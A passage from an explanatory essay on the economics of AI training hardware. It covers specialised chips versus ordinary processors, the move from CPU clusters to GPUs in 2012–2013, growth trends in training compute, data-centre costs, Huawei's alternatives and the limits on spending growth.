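The specialised chip is the better choice if its speed advantage is larger than this average.

If a company makes 167,000 specialised chips, each one costs $230, which would pay for 9.2 years of ordinary processors. Thompson and Spanuth use American government estimates that performance per dollar improved by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 and 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. At 48%, the ordinary processors average about ten times their starting speed over that time, so the specialised chip has to be at least ten times as fast, compared with only 1.5 times at 8%.

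| Speed advantage | Chips needed at 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The direction of this result is convincing, but the numbers in the last column are less so. With only 15,000 chips made, each costs $2,050, and the model compares it with 82 years of ordinary processors. The model also leaves out the option of buying several ordinary processors at once. With 81,000 chips made, each costs $420. For a job that divides perfectly, a buyer could spend that on four ordinary processors and beat a specialised chip that is only twice as fast. Compared with buying several ordinary processors, the specialised chip breaks even at about 200,000 chips. This case is common because jobs that divide well are also the ones that suit specialised chips best.

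The 8% figure is disputed too. Flamm discusses a study that found Intel's quality-adjusted prices had kept falling as fast as ever. He thinks its statistical model left out important features of the chips, and his own estimates show a marked slowdown.

The fixed costs can also be much higher. The later journal version of *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* puts them at about $80 million for a chip made with the newest technology, which multiplies every number in the table by 2.7. Rewriting the software, at Thompson and Spanuth's figure of $11 a line, would add about $1 million for a program of 100,000 lines and about $500 million for one as large as Microsoft Office.

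The calculations that gain most from specialised processors are highly parallel and predictable, need little data from memory for each operation, and can tolerate rounded numbers. A typical graphics processor runs at about a third of the clock speed of an ordinary processor but does about a hundred times as many calculations per clock cycle. In 2018, for the first time, specialised processors supplied more than half of the computing power that new machines added to the TOP500 list of supercomputers.

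Some users cannot easily switch to specialised chips. Databases run well on many ordinary cores but are poorly suited to specialised hardware. A scientist with an unusual calculation may need only a few chips, and thousands of small users would find it hard to organise a joint order. Cloud companies can help by paying for the design and renting out the chips. Adapting a program to a specialised chip already developed for another market costs even less, as researchers did when they trained neural networks on graphics processors.

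## Sixteen thousand processor cores against a few graphics cards, 2012 and 2013

In 2012 Google presented one of the largest neural networks yet trained, which it had trained using only ordinary processors. A neural network calculates its answer through a long series of multiplications and additions, using adjustable numbers called parameters. To train the network, a computer runs it on examples and calculates the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. The computer then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the whole process many thousands of times.

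### Google's thousand machines

According to Google, most earlier networks had only 1 million to 10 million connections because training took so much computation. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) described a network with a billion parameters, trained for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores. The training data was 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. Afterwards, one unit in the network could tell faces from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always guessing "not a face".

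Google's software, DistBelief, split the network's parameters among 169 machines (model parallelism) and ran five copies of the network on different parts of the data (data parallelism). Each copy fetched the latest parameters from a central group of servers, calculated a gradient from 100 images and sent it back without waiting for the other copies. The copies therefore often worked with slightly outdated parameters, but this did little harm in practice. A slow machine held up only one copy.

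Dean, Corrado and colleagues wrote in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* that Google had not used graphics processors (GPUs) because a GPU gave little speedup when the network did not fit in its memory, which was usually less than 6 gigabytes. Google's next network had 1.7 billion parameters, which took up 6.8 gigabytes at four bytes each.

Splitting that network among 81 machines made it only about 12 times as fast as on one, a parallel efficiency of 15%. Each training step therefore used almost seven times as much machine time as it would on a single machine. A speech network with 42 million parameters ran fastest on eight machines, at 2.2 times its speed on one, and slowed down when Google spread it over more.

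Google ran many copies of the speech network at once and trained it in less than a tenth of the time that one GPU needed. The test measured only time, and it compared a large number of machines with a single card, so it is weak evidence about price-performance.

### What a graphics processor does differently

An ordinary core uses much of its circuitry to run one sequence of instructions quickly. A GPU instead has many simple arithmetic units, and groups of them carry out the same instruction on different data, much as ILLIAC IV's processing elements did. iTnews' *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law* notes that one GPU can have thousands of these units, which manufacturers also call cores.

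Neural networks suit this design because most of the work in training them is multiplying matrices. The GPU can calculate each number in the result separately, so the parallel fraction is very high. It also uses each number it reads from memory many times. If 96 units of a network process the same part of 96 images, the GPU uses every parameter for 96 images and every image value for 96 units, which comes to about 96 FLOPs per number read. Adding two columns of numbers, the job that badly slowed the CM-5, takes three memory transfers for each FLOP.

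Programmers still had to arrange the work in this form. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) built a version of Google's network for Nvidia's GTX 680, a video game card. ("COTS" means "commodity off-the-shelf".) Their first program ran at 300 billion FLOP/s on cards capable of more than a trillion, because each unit took input from its own small patch of the image and the matrices were mostly zeros. They then changed the network so that blocks of units shared a patch, and the main calculations ran at 700 to 885 billion FLOP/s.

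### Eight seconds to copy a gradient

With such fast cards, the connections between the machines became the bottleneck. Coates and colleagues considered giving every card a full copy of a neural network with 250 million parameters. A card could calculate the gradient for one image in milliseconds, but the gradient takes up a gigabyte, or 8 gigabits, and ordinary Ethernet carried about one gigabit a second. Copying the gradient to another machine would therefore take at least eight seconds.

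A card that needs 5 milliseconds per image would process a batch of 96 images in about half a second and then wait eight seconds for the copying. It would be busy only 6% of the time, so a faster card would barely help. Google's slower processors had been easier to keep busy because they took longer to do the arithmetic between messages.

Coates and colleagues linked their servers with Infiniband, a type of network common in supercomputers, which carried up to 56 gigabits a second. At that speed, copying the gradient would take about a seventh of a second. But each card had only 4 gigabytes of memory, so a neural network with billions of parameters would not fit on one card.

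They therefore split the network between the cards. With four cards, for example, each card holds a quarter of every image, the units that process that quarter, and those units' parameters. The parameters never have to move between cards. A card has to fetch only the values just across the border, for units whose patches overlap two quarters.

For images 200 pixels wide and patches 20 pixels wide, with three colour values per pixel, a border strip holds at most 100 × 20 × 3 values per image. For 96 images this is about 2.3 megabytes, over 400 times less than the full gradient. Ethernet would need 18 milliseconds to send it and Infiniband a third of a millisecond. The difference still mattered because the cards had to exchange values at every layer, in both directions, and wait each time.

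This method works well only when each unit takes input from a small part of the image. It also needs a large network, so that each card has enough arithmetic to do between messages. Coates and colleagues found that adding many cards hardly sped up their smaller networks.

### Three machines, then sixteen

Three servers with four graphics cards each trained a billion-parameter network in a couple of days. The comparison with Google's 1,000 machines is approximate, since the two groups used different network designs and training methods. In tests like Google's, a 1.8-billion-parameter network trained on the smaller cluster recognised faces with 88.2% accuracy, which was no worse than Google's result.

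Nvidia's *Accelerating AI with GPUs* describes this as 12 GPUs matching 2,000 ordinary processors. Nvidia had an interest in the result, since it sold the cards and one of its researchers worked on the project, but its count of 2,000 Google processors agrees with the paper if each one had eight cores.

The GPUs' advantage probably did not come from total peak speed. If each of Google's cores had a peak of 20 billion FLOP/s, which is plausible for a server core of the time, the cluster had a total peak of 320 trillion FLOP/s. Twelve cards could reach about 12 trillion with well-written code. Unless Google's run needed far more arithmetic in total, most of the cluster's capacity went unused, as its 15% efficiency on 81 machines would suggest.

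Coates and colleagues then used 16 servers with 64 cards to train a network with 11.2 billion parameters. The parameters alone took up 45 gigabytes, so storing them required at least 12 cards. One pass through 10 million images took about 17 hours, and the whole training run took roughly three days.

The larger network was less accurate, scoring 86.5% for faces and 69.4% for cats, while the smaller one scored 88.2% and 73.0%. Coates and colleagues had made more computing affordable but had not yet found a good use for it. They suggested that networks of this size might need new algorithms.

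### The reported costs

The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear*, citing Wired, put the cost of Google's equipment at around $1 million and that of the GPU system at around $20,000. The article wrongly implies that the $20,000 system trained the 11-billion-parameter network. SlashGear's *NVIDIA GPU neural network makes Google's cat-spotter look dumb* gives a price of over $400 per card, so the 64 cards used to train that network would alone have cost more than $25,000. The $20,000 figure fits the three-server system, whose 12 cards cost about $5,000.

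The $1 million figure is also doubtful. It allows only $1,000 for each 16-core machine, while the PC-class servers in Google's 2003 comparison cost about $3,200 each. But Google ran the experiment in its existing data centres and could use the machines for other work afterwards. If $1 million of equipment lasts three years, three days of depreciation come to about $2,700. Neither total seems to include the programmers' time, which was considerable for the GPU system.

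The fiftyfold gap is therefore only a rough guide, but it was large enough to change who could do the research, because a university laboratory could afford three servers but not a thousand.

### From a better component to clusters of it

Google presented its network at a machine-learning conference in 2012, and Coates and colleagues presented theirs at the same conference a year later. Andrew Ng of Stanford had worked on both. Waiting a year for cheaper hardware would not normally make such a difference, because at Epoch AI's doubling time for machine-learning GPUs, price-performance improves by a factor of only about 1.4 a year. Most of the gain came from switching to a different kind of chip that was already on sale and learning how to program and connect it.

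GPUs were already producing winning results with smaller networks. In September 2012 AlexNet, a network with 60 million parameters trained on two GPUs in a single computer, won the ImageNet competition for recognising objects in photographs. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives AlexNet's error rate as 15%, against 26% for the runner-up.

Adding more cards was not easy at first. *Multi-GPU Training of ConvNets* (2013) tested several ways of training a network like AlexNet.

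| GPUs | How the work was divided | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 10.5 days |
| 2 | Split network | 6.6 days |
| 2 | Separate copies | 7.0 days |
| 4 | Separate copies | 7.2 days |
| 4 | Both methods | 4.8 days |

The best arrangement of four cards had a speedup of 2.2, or 55% efficiency. That could still be good value. If a computer cost $1,600 without its cards and each card cost $400, four cards would give a costup of only 1.6. But using four separate copies was slightly slower than using two.

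Although GPUs had replaced a large cluster of ordinary processors, they then made large clusters worth building again. A GPU cluster was a much better purchase than it had been in 2011 because each card did far more work per dollar than an ordinary processor, AlexNet had shown that the results were valuable, and Coates and colleagues had shown how to connect dozens of cards.

### Why training compute began to outgrow the chips

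Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. If researchers keep using one or a few processors for about the same length of time, training compute can grow only as fast as the processors improve. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have increased it only 7-fold.

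The full analysis, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, attributed most of the growth to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Its estimates for individual projects show this. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 FLOP per second for a day, or 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

| Project | GPUs | Days | Peak per GPU (trillion FLOP/s) | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
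| AlexNet | 2 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 0.006 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 8 | 10 | 3.5 | 0.09 |
| Xception (image recognition) | 60 | 30 | 8.5 | 5 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 800 | 28 | 4.2 | 31 |

Compute rose about 5,400-fold from the first row to the last. The number of GPUs rose 400-fold, the training time 5-fold and the speed of each GPU only 2.7-fold. The last project is an extreme case because it trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design, and these could run separately, like search queries at Google. OpenAI assumed that GPUs did useful work at a third of their peak speed and expected its estimates to be right only within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for differences this large.

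OpenAI found in an addendum covering 1959 to 2012 that compute had doubled about every two years. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, found much the same with a larger set of 123 models, but dated the start of faster growth to 2010. They noted that researchers had trained neural networks on GPUs since at least 2006, and that several deep networks had beaten older methods before AlexNet. The doubling time is nearly the same with either date, at 5.6 months from 2010 and 5.7 months from 2012.

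Sevilla and colleagues also proposed a third era, beginning in late 2015 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. From then on, large companies trained some models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of the time. The compute used to train these large models grew more slowly, doubling about every ten months. The evidence for a separate era is thin, because it rests on 16 models that the researchers first picked out by eye. They said they were not confident in the distinction.

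The 3.4-month doubling time that OpenAI found did not last. Sevilla and colleagues found a similar 3.7 months for roughly the same years, so their overall estimate differs from OpenAI's mainly because of later years. They cite a finding that GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. At OpenAI's rate, it would have needed about 550 times as much.

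In May 2024 Epoch AI re-estimated the trend with three times as much data and found growth of 4.1 times a year for notable models since 2010. For models among the ten largest at their release, growth had slowed to about 4.2 times a year after 2018. The table converts the main estimates to the same units.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, all models | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5 times |
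| OpenAI, largest training runs | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, excluding the large models | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large models | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3 times |
| Epoch AI, ten largest models | 2018–2024 | 5.8 months | 4.2 times |

Epoch AI tentatively attributes the slowdown to the small size of experiments in the early 2010s compared with the computing power already available. A laboratory could multiply its compute by using a few more cards. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, some 20,000 times AlexNet's total, developers needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to build and cost far more. Even so, compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, much faster than chips have improved, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures.

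## What has driven the growth of AI training compute

Training compute can grow faster than chips improve because chip speed is only one of the factors that determine it:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × time

According to leaked figures cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4, the language model it released in 2023, on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s. If the chips did useful work at one-third of that speed on average, 95 days of training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 40 million times as much as AlexNet.

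Because the factors multiply, researchers use logarithms to work out how much each contributed to growth. Suppose compute rises eightfold because a developer uses twice as many chips and each chip is four times as fast. Eightfold growth is three doublings, and two came from faster chips, so chip speed accounts for two-thirds of the growth.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI did this calculation for models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest of their time.

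| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 1.50 to 1.91 | 40% |
| Length of the training run | 1.53 times | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
| Peak speed of each chip | 1.41 times | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6 times a year, but total compute for these models grew 4.2 times a year. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, since it does not know all three factors for every model. Utilisation may explain a little of the gap. It rose about 1.1 times a year among the 22 models with an estimate, which would account for 7% of the growth.

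A developer who kept using the same number of chips for the same length of time would have increased training compute by a factor of only 1.41 a year. That is a doubling every two years, about the pace before 2010. Among the five largest models, the number of chips accounted for an even larger share of the growth, at 48%.

Data on the clusters themselves show a similar pattern. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI clusters had doubled every nine months, growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The researchers, quoted in ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*, attribute this to the number of chips and the performance of each chip, which both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. If runs on these clusters also became 1.53 times longer each year, training compute would have grown by a factor of 3.9 a year.

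### Spending and price-performance

More chips and longer runs both cost money, so the growth can also be divided between spending and price-performance. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and training costs are rising by a factor of 3.5 a year. Price-performance has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Multiplying the growth in costs by the growth in price-performance gives 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2, close to the growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth.

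The periods don't match exactly, because the price series covers only purchases from 2023 to 2025, but a longer comparison gives the same rate. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the 2016 P100 after inflation and has roughly 200 times the performance. That makes it 37 times as cost-effective, an improvement of 49% a year over nine years.

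The table shows what buyers were getting at the end of 2025. The shares follow from Epoch AI's spending estimates.

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Share of spending, last quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.0 | 1% |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.8 | 26% |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.3 | 53% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.4 | 2% |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.9 | 3% |
| Others | 2.4 | 15% |

Google's and Amazon's chips look so cheap partly because the two companies design them for their own data centres, so Epoch AI counts only what they pay their manufacturing partners. Its prices for Nvidia chips include Nvidia's profit. An outside customer who rents a TPU from Google would not get the same low price.

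The 49% may also be too high for training. Epoch AI's price series multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, and it apparently uses the newest chips' speed on 4-bit numbers. Developers have usually trained models with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) counts a B300, the GPU in the GB300, as only about 2.5 H100s. At Epoch AI's price of roughly $40,000, a B300 offers 1.6 times as much compute per dollar as a $26,000 H100, not 2.3 times.

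On that measure, Nvidia's price-performance has improved by about 30% a year since early 2023, and higher spending would account for about five-sixths of the growth in training compute. Whichever rate is right, most of the growth has come from higher spending.

### What a large cluster costs

The industry usually describes an AI data centre's size by its power. One gigawatt is enough for about a million American homes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that a cluster whose servers draw one gigawatt typically costs $44 billion to build. About $30 billion goes to computing hardware and the other $14 billion to the building, land, construction work, and electrical and cooling equipment.

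Other estimates vary widely. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports an estimate by the broker Bernstein that is well below the $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt that Nvidia quotes. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate by Foxconn, which assembles servers, for data centers that use Nvidia's next generation of chips.

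| Estimate | Cost per gigawatt | Share for computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, GB200 chips | $35 billion | 58% |
| Epoch AI, typical site | $44 billion | 68% |
| Foxconn, Vera Rubin chips | up to $47 billion | 69% |

The estimates may differ partly because some are per gigawatt of server power and others are per gigawatt of facility power. A whole facility draws about 1.3 times as much power as its servers, mainly because of cooling. Epoch AI's estimate is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

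To annualize these sums, Epoch AI charges 24% of the price of the servers and network and 13% of the price of the building each year, which covers wear and the cost of capital. For the $44 billion cluster, that is $7.2 billion for the servers and network and $1.8 billion for the building. Electricity adds about $0.6 billion if the servers run at 71% of capacity on average and power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total in Epoch AI's own model, which uses somewhat different equipment prices and includes staff and taxes, is $8.5 billion a year.

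Electricity is therefore only about 6% of the cost, compared with a sixth for power and cooling in Google's 2003 example. Foxconn expects to spend $1.3 billion a year on power, but it puts hardware depreciation at six times that. Chips are so expensive that it is worth paying more for power if that gets them running sooner. xAI, now part of SpaceX, did this at Colossus 2, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that the company installed gas turbines just across the border in Mississippi to get the site running quickly.

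There is little evidence that large clusters cost less per unit of computing. Epoch AI estimated a yearly cost of $10.8 million per megawatt for a 100-megawatt site and $8.5 million per megawatt for a gigawatt site, but the gigawatt estimate also used newer servers and other updated prices, so the difference is not evidence of an economy of scale.

Networks tend to make large clusters more expensive. According to Epoch AI, each chip in Nvidia's 72-chip rack can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others in the rack, but only 100 gigabytes a second to chips in other racks. Matching the higher speed between racks would require many more switches and cables, and more power. Builders accept the slower connections, which make training somewhat less efficient when a run covers very many racks.

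The largest buyers do gain from their size if they design their own chips, because they can spread the design cost over many more chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom, Google's partner in making TPUs, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. That is nearly ten times the 83,000 chips that Thompson and Spanuth thought could cover the cost of designing a very fast specialised chip, although modern AI chips cost far more to design than they assumed.

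### The price of waiting a year

If price-performance grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, a developer who wants ten times as much compute for the same money has to wait 5.8 years. The compute used in the largest training runs actually grew by a factor of 5 a year, so it increased tenfold in about 17 months.

Waiting one year makes the same performance a third cheaper, which would cut the gigawatt cluster's hardware bill from $30 billion to $20.1 billion. The building would cost the same unless the newer chips needed less power. So at first sight, building now pays if using the cluster a year earlier is worth more than a third of the hardware bill.

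That estimate is too low for two reasons. First, a developer who waits keeps the money for a year. At 10% interest, paying $20.1 billion in a year is equivalent to paying $18.3 billion today, which raises the saving from waiting to $11.7 billion. Second, a developer who buys now has to make every later replacement a year sooner. If hardware lasts five years, this brings the cost of the first year's use to $12.8 billion, or 43% of the hardware bill.

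| Growth in price-performance | Saving on hardware after a year | Time to a tenfold gain | Cost of the first year's use, as a share of the hardware bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23% | 8.8 years | 36% |
| 36% | 26% | 7.5 years | 38% |
| 49% | 33% | 5.8 years | 43% |
| 66% | 40% | 4.5 years | 48% |

The second and fourth rows are the ends of Epoch AI's plausible range. At 49% a year, the cost of the first year rises to 50% of the bill if the hardware lasts three years and falls to 40% if it lasts seven. Epoch AI's yearly charge of 24% is much lower because it spreads the cost evenly, although hardware is worth most when it is new.

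Rental prices give a rough test of whether a year's use is worth that much. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on rented computing in 2025. OpenAI's capacity grew that year from the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s to 1.7 million. If the growth was steady, OpenAI paid about $15,000 per H100-equivalent for the year.

A gigawatt of servers like those at Colossus 2 amounts to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Adding the yearly cost of the building and electricity to the $12.8 billion gives $15.2 billion, or about $13,000 per H100-equivalent. At 2025 rents, building immediately was therefore slightly better than waiting. Rents rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which made early building look far better. A glut like the one reported that November could reverse this.

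The comparison leaves out what a developer might lose by having too little compute to meet demand. Sales at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rose from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. For a company growing that fast, a year without enough chips could cost much more than waiting would save on hardware. By contrast, few of Bell's users in 1992 had programs ready to run, so they had little to lose by waiting.

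Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, although the time from the start of work to one gigawatt ranges from 1 to 3.6 years among the sites it tracks. A developer deciding at the end of 2026 could therefore open in late 2028, or in late 2029 by waiting a year. Construction time doesn't change the percentage saved by waiting, but it means the developer has to guess customer demand two years ahead.

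It can start the building now and buy the chips later. In two years, the performance that costs $30 billion today should cost $13.5 billion. Finishing the building before the chips arrive is much cheaper than the reverse, because an empty building costs about $150 million a month, whereas $30 billion of idle chips cost over $1 billion a month.

Price-performance improves in steps, so the saving from waiting also varies from year to year. Based on the average chip sold in each year, waiting would have saved 19% from 2023 to 2024 and 48% from 2024 to 2025.

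### Huawei's larger number of weaker chips

Chinese companies have a different choice because American export controls stop them from buying the best chips. Huawei designs its own Ascend chips, but the controls also stop its manufacturer from buying the machines needed to make transistors as small as those in Nvidia's chips. Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them.

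Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend chips into one system. According to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*, the system also has 192 ordinary processors and spreads over 16 racks, connected by 6,912 optical modules. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the system's price at about $8 million. The table compares it with the Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 chips. The Nvidia price is Bernstein's estimate for the computing hardware, and the power figures are rough estimates derived from two data centres that use such chips.

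| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Capacity of each chip (H100 = 1) | 0.76 | 2.5 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 292 | 180 |
| Price | $8 million | $3.4 million |
| Price per H100-equivalent | $27,000 | $19,000 |
| Power | about 580 kilowatts | about 150 kilowatts |

Huawei's system has 1.6 times the computing capacity of Nvidia's, though ChinaTalk puts the figure at nearly double. Huawei's system uses over five times as many chips and nearly four times as much power. Each unit of computing costs about 45% more, which a buyer who cannot get Nvidia chips may well accept.

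Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is a larger example of this. Cottier and Bye estimated how much power the buildings could use from satellite images of the cooling equipment, and the number of chips from Huawei's sales. They concluded that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B were running there. The first column below uses Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, and the second gives Colossus 2 as of August 2026.

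| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Server power | 170 megawatts | 946 megawatts |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 2.1 kilowatts | 0.85 kilowatts |
| Estimated capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |

Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, though Horinger's capacity could plausibly be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. By November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which would lower that figure to about 5%.

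The costs in the table are weak evidence of what Huawei paid, because both come to about $38 million per megawatt and Epoch AI seems to have applied the same rate to both sites. On those figures, a unit of computing costs two and a half times as much at Horinger as at the other site, but only because it uses two and a half times as much power.

ChinaTalk estimates that constructing a 400-megawatt data centre, without the computers, costs $2.4 billion in China and $4 billion in the United States. But with chips as energy-inefficient as those at Horinger, a Chinese data centre would need nearly 1,000 megawatts to match the computing capacity of 400 megawatts of Nvidia servers. Constructing it would cost about $5.9 billion, more than the 400-megawatt data centre in the United States.

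Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's Ascend 950DT, due in late 2026, will cost about $20,000. At that price, it would do less than a third as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as Nvidia's B300, but could move about as much data to and from memory. Memory speed matters for running a trained model, because the chip often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. Huawei's software is also less developed than Nvidia's. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

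The greatest obstacle to using more chips is that Huawei cannot make enough of them. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips placed next to the processor. It has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory, and Chinese factories are only beginning to make their own.

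TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a plan for at least 160,000 Huawei 950DT chips at one site. That is half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Each has roughly half the capacity of an H100, so the cluster would be about as powerful as Horinger is now.

### How long spending can keep growing

Nvidia's customers will also run into supply limits if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of only 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. At these rates, the largest training run's share of the world's chips doubles every year.

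The largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is still only about 1% of what the world's AI chips could perform in 100 days. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that those chips were equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Each H100 does roughly 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so at one-third utilisation all of them could perform about 6 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. If the largest run's share doubled every year, a single run would need every AI chip in the world in about seven years.

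Companies would reach other limits long before then, because they also need chips to serve their users and run experiments. OpenAI's computing capacity has grown about fourfold each year, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI supposes that the two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, start with a fifth of the world's AI computing capacity and quadruple their capacity each year while the total triples. They would have 80% of the total within five years, and after that they could grow only as fast as chip production.

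Speeding up production would take far more money. Total capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world economic output. If price-performance improves by 49% a year, quadrupling the production of new computing each year would require spending to grow 2.7-fold annually. Spending would then rise from $1 trillion to about $19 trillion after three years, nearly a fifth of current world output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

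The large cloud companies are near the limit of what they can pay for out of income. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They can still borrow, and Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI, who studied Anthropic's plans in August, concluded that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth.

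Individual sites have grown faster than the supply of chips. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year. The record for power has doubled every ten months, or grown by a factor of 2.3 each year. Capacity has grown faster than power because each year chips do about 1.4 times as much work for the same power as the year before.

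This growth has exceeded some cautious forecasts. In the conservative scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the hardware for the largest training run costs $30 billion in 2030. Colossus 2 should pass that in early 2027, when Epoch AI projects that the site's total cost will be $58 billion, perhaps $40 billion of it for hardware. However, SpaceX shares the site with Anthropic and the coding-tool maker Cursor, so a single training run may use only part of it. Epoch AI's median scenario has a $200 billion cluster by 2030, after which spending grows by only 20% a year.

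Longer training runs will probably also stop helping by about 2027, according to Epoch AI, because better hardware and methods would overtake a run that lasted more than about nine months. Developers would then have to add chips even faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

### The pause in very large pretraining runs

Growth in OpenAI's pretraining compute had already paused. Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Each of OpenAI's main GPT models up to GPT-4 had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. At that rate, GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining, but it used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released that February.

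Transformer gives two explanations. The first is that OpenAI was short of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that it had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably for months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve users and test new training methods. The second is that developers had found that giving existing models further training in reasoning brought similar gains, for a time, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

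The largest training runs also had disappointing results. In You's view, OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it much better than smaller competitors. Research into training methods, which also uses a great deal of compute, may have been the better investment that year.

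The pause may have been temporary, since further training in reasoning was itself becoming expensive. You's forecast put the first pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP no earlier than 2027. Public records cannot show whether one has happened sooner, because developers have disclosed little about their largest models since early 2025. Epoch AI puts Grok 3, released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. In mid-2026 the largest run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the record had kept growing fivefold each year from Grok 3, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by then.

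Some developers have probably trained larger models without publishing the figures. The hardware is available now. At one-third utilisation, all the chips at Colossus 2 could perform 10^27 FLOP in a little over three weeks.

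## How long a training run should last when hardware keeps improving

A developer can increase training compute without buying more chips by making each run longer. But chips and methods improve in the meantime, so a rival who starts later may finish with a better model. The same problem arises with any computation that takes years, and astronomers worked out the basic rule in 1999.

### When to start a long computation

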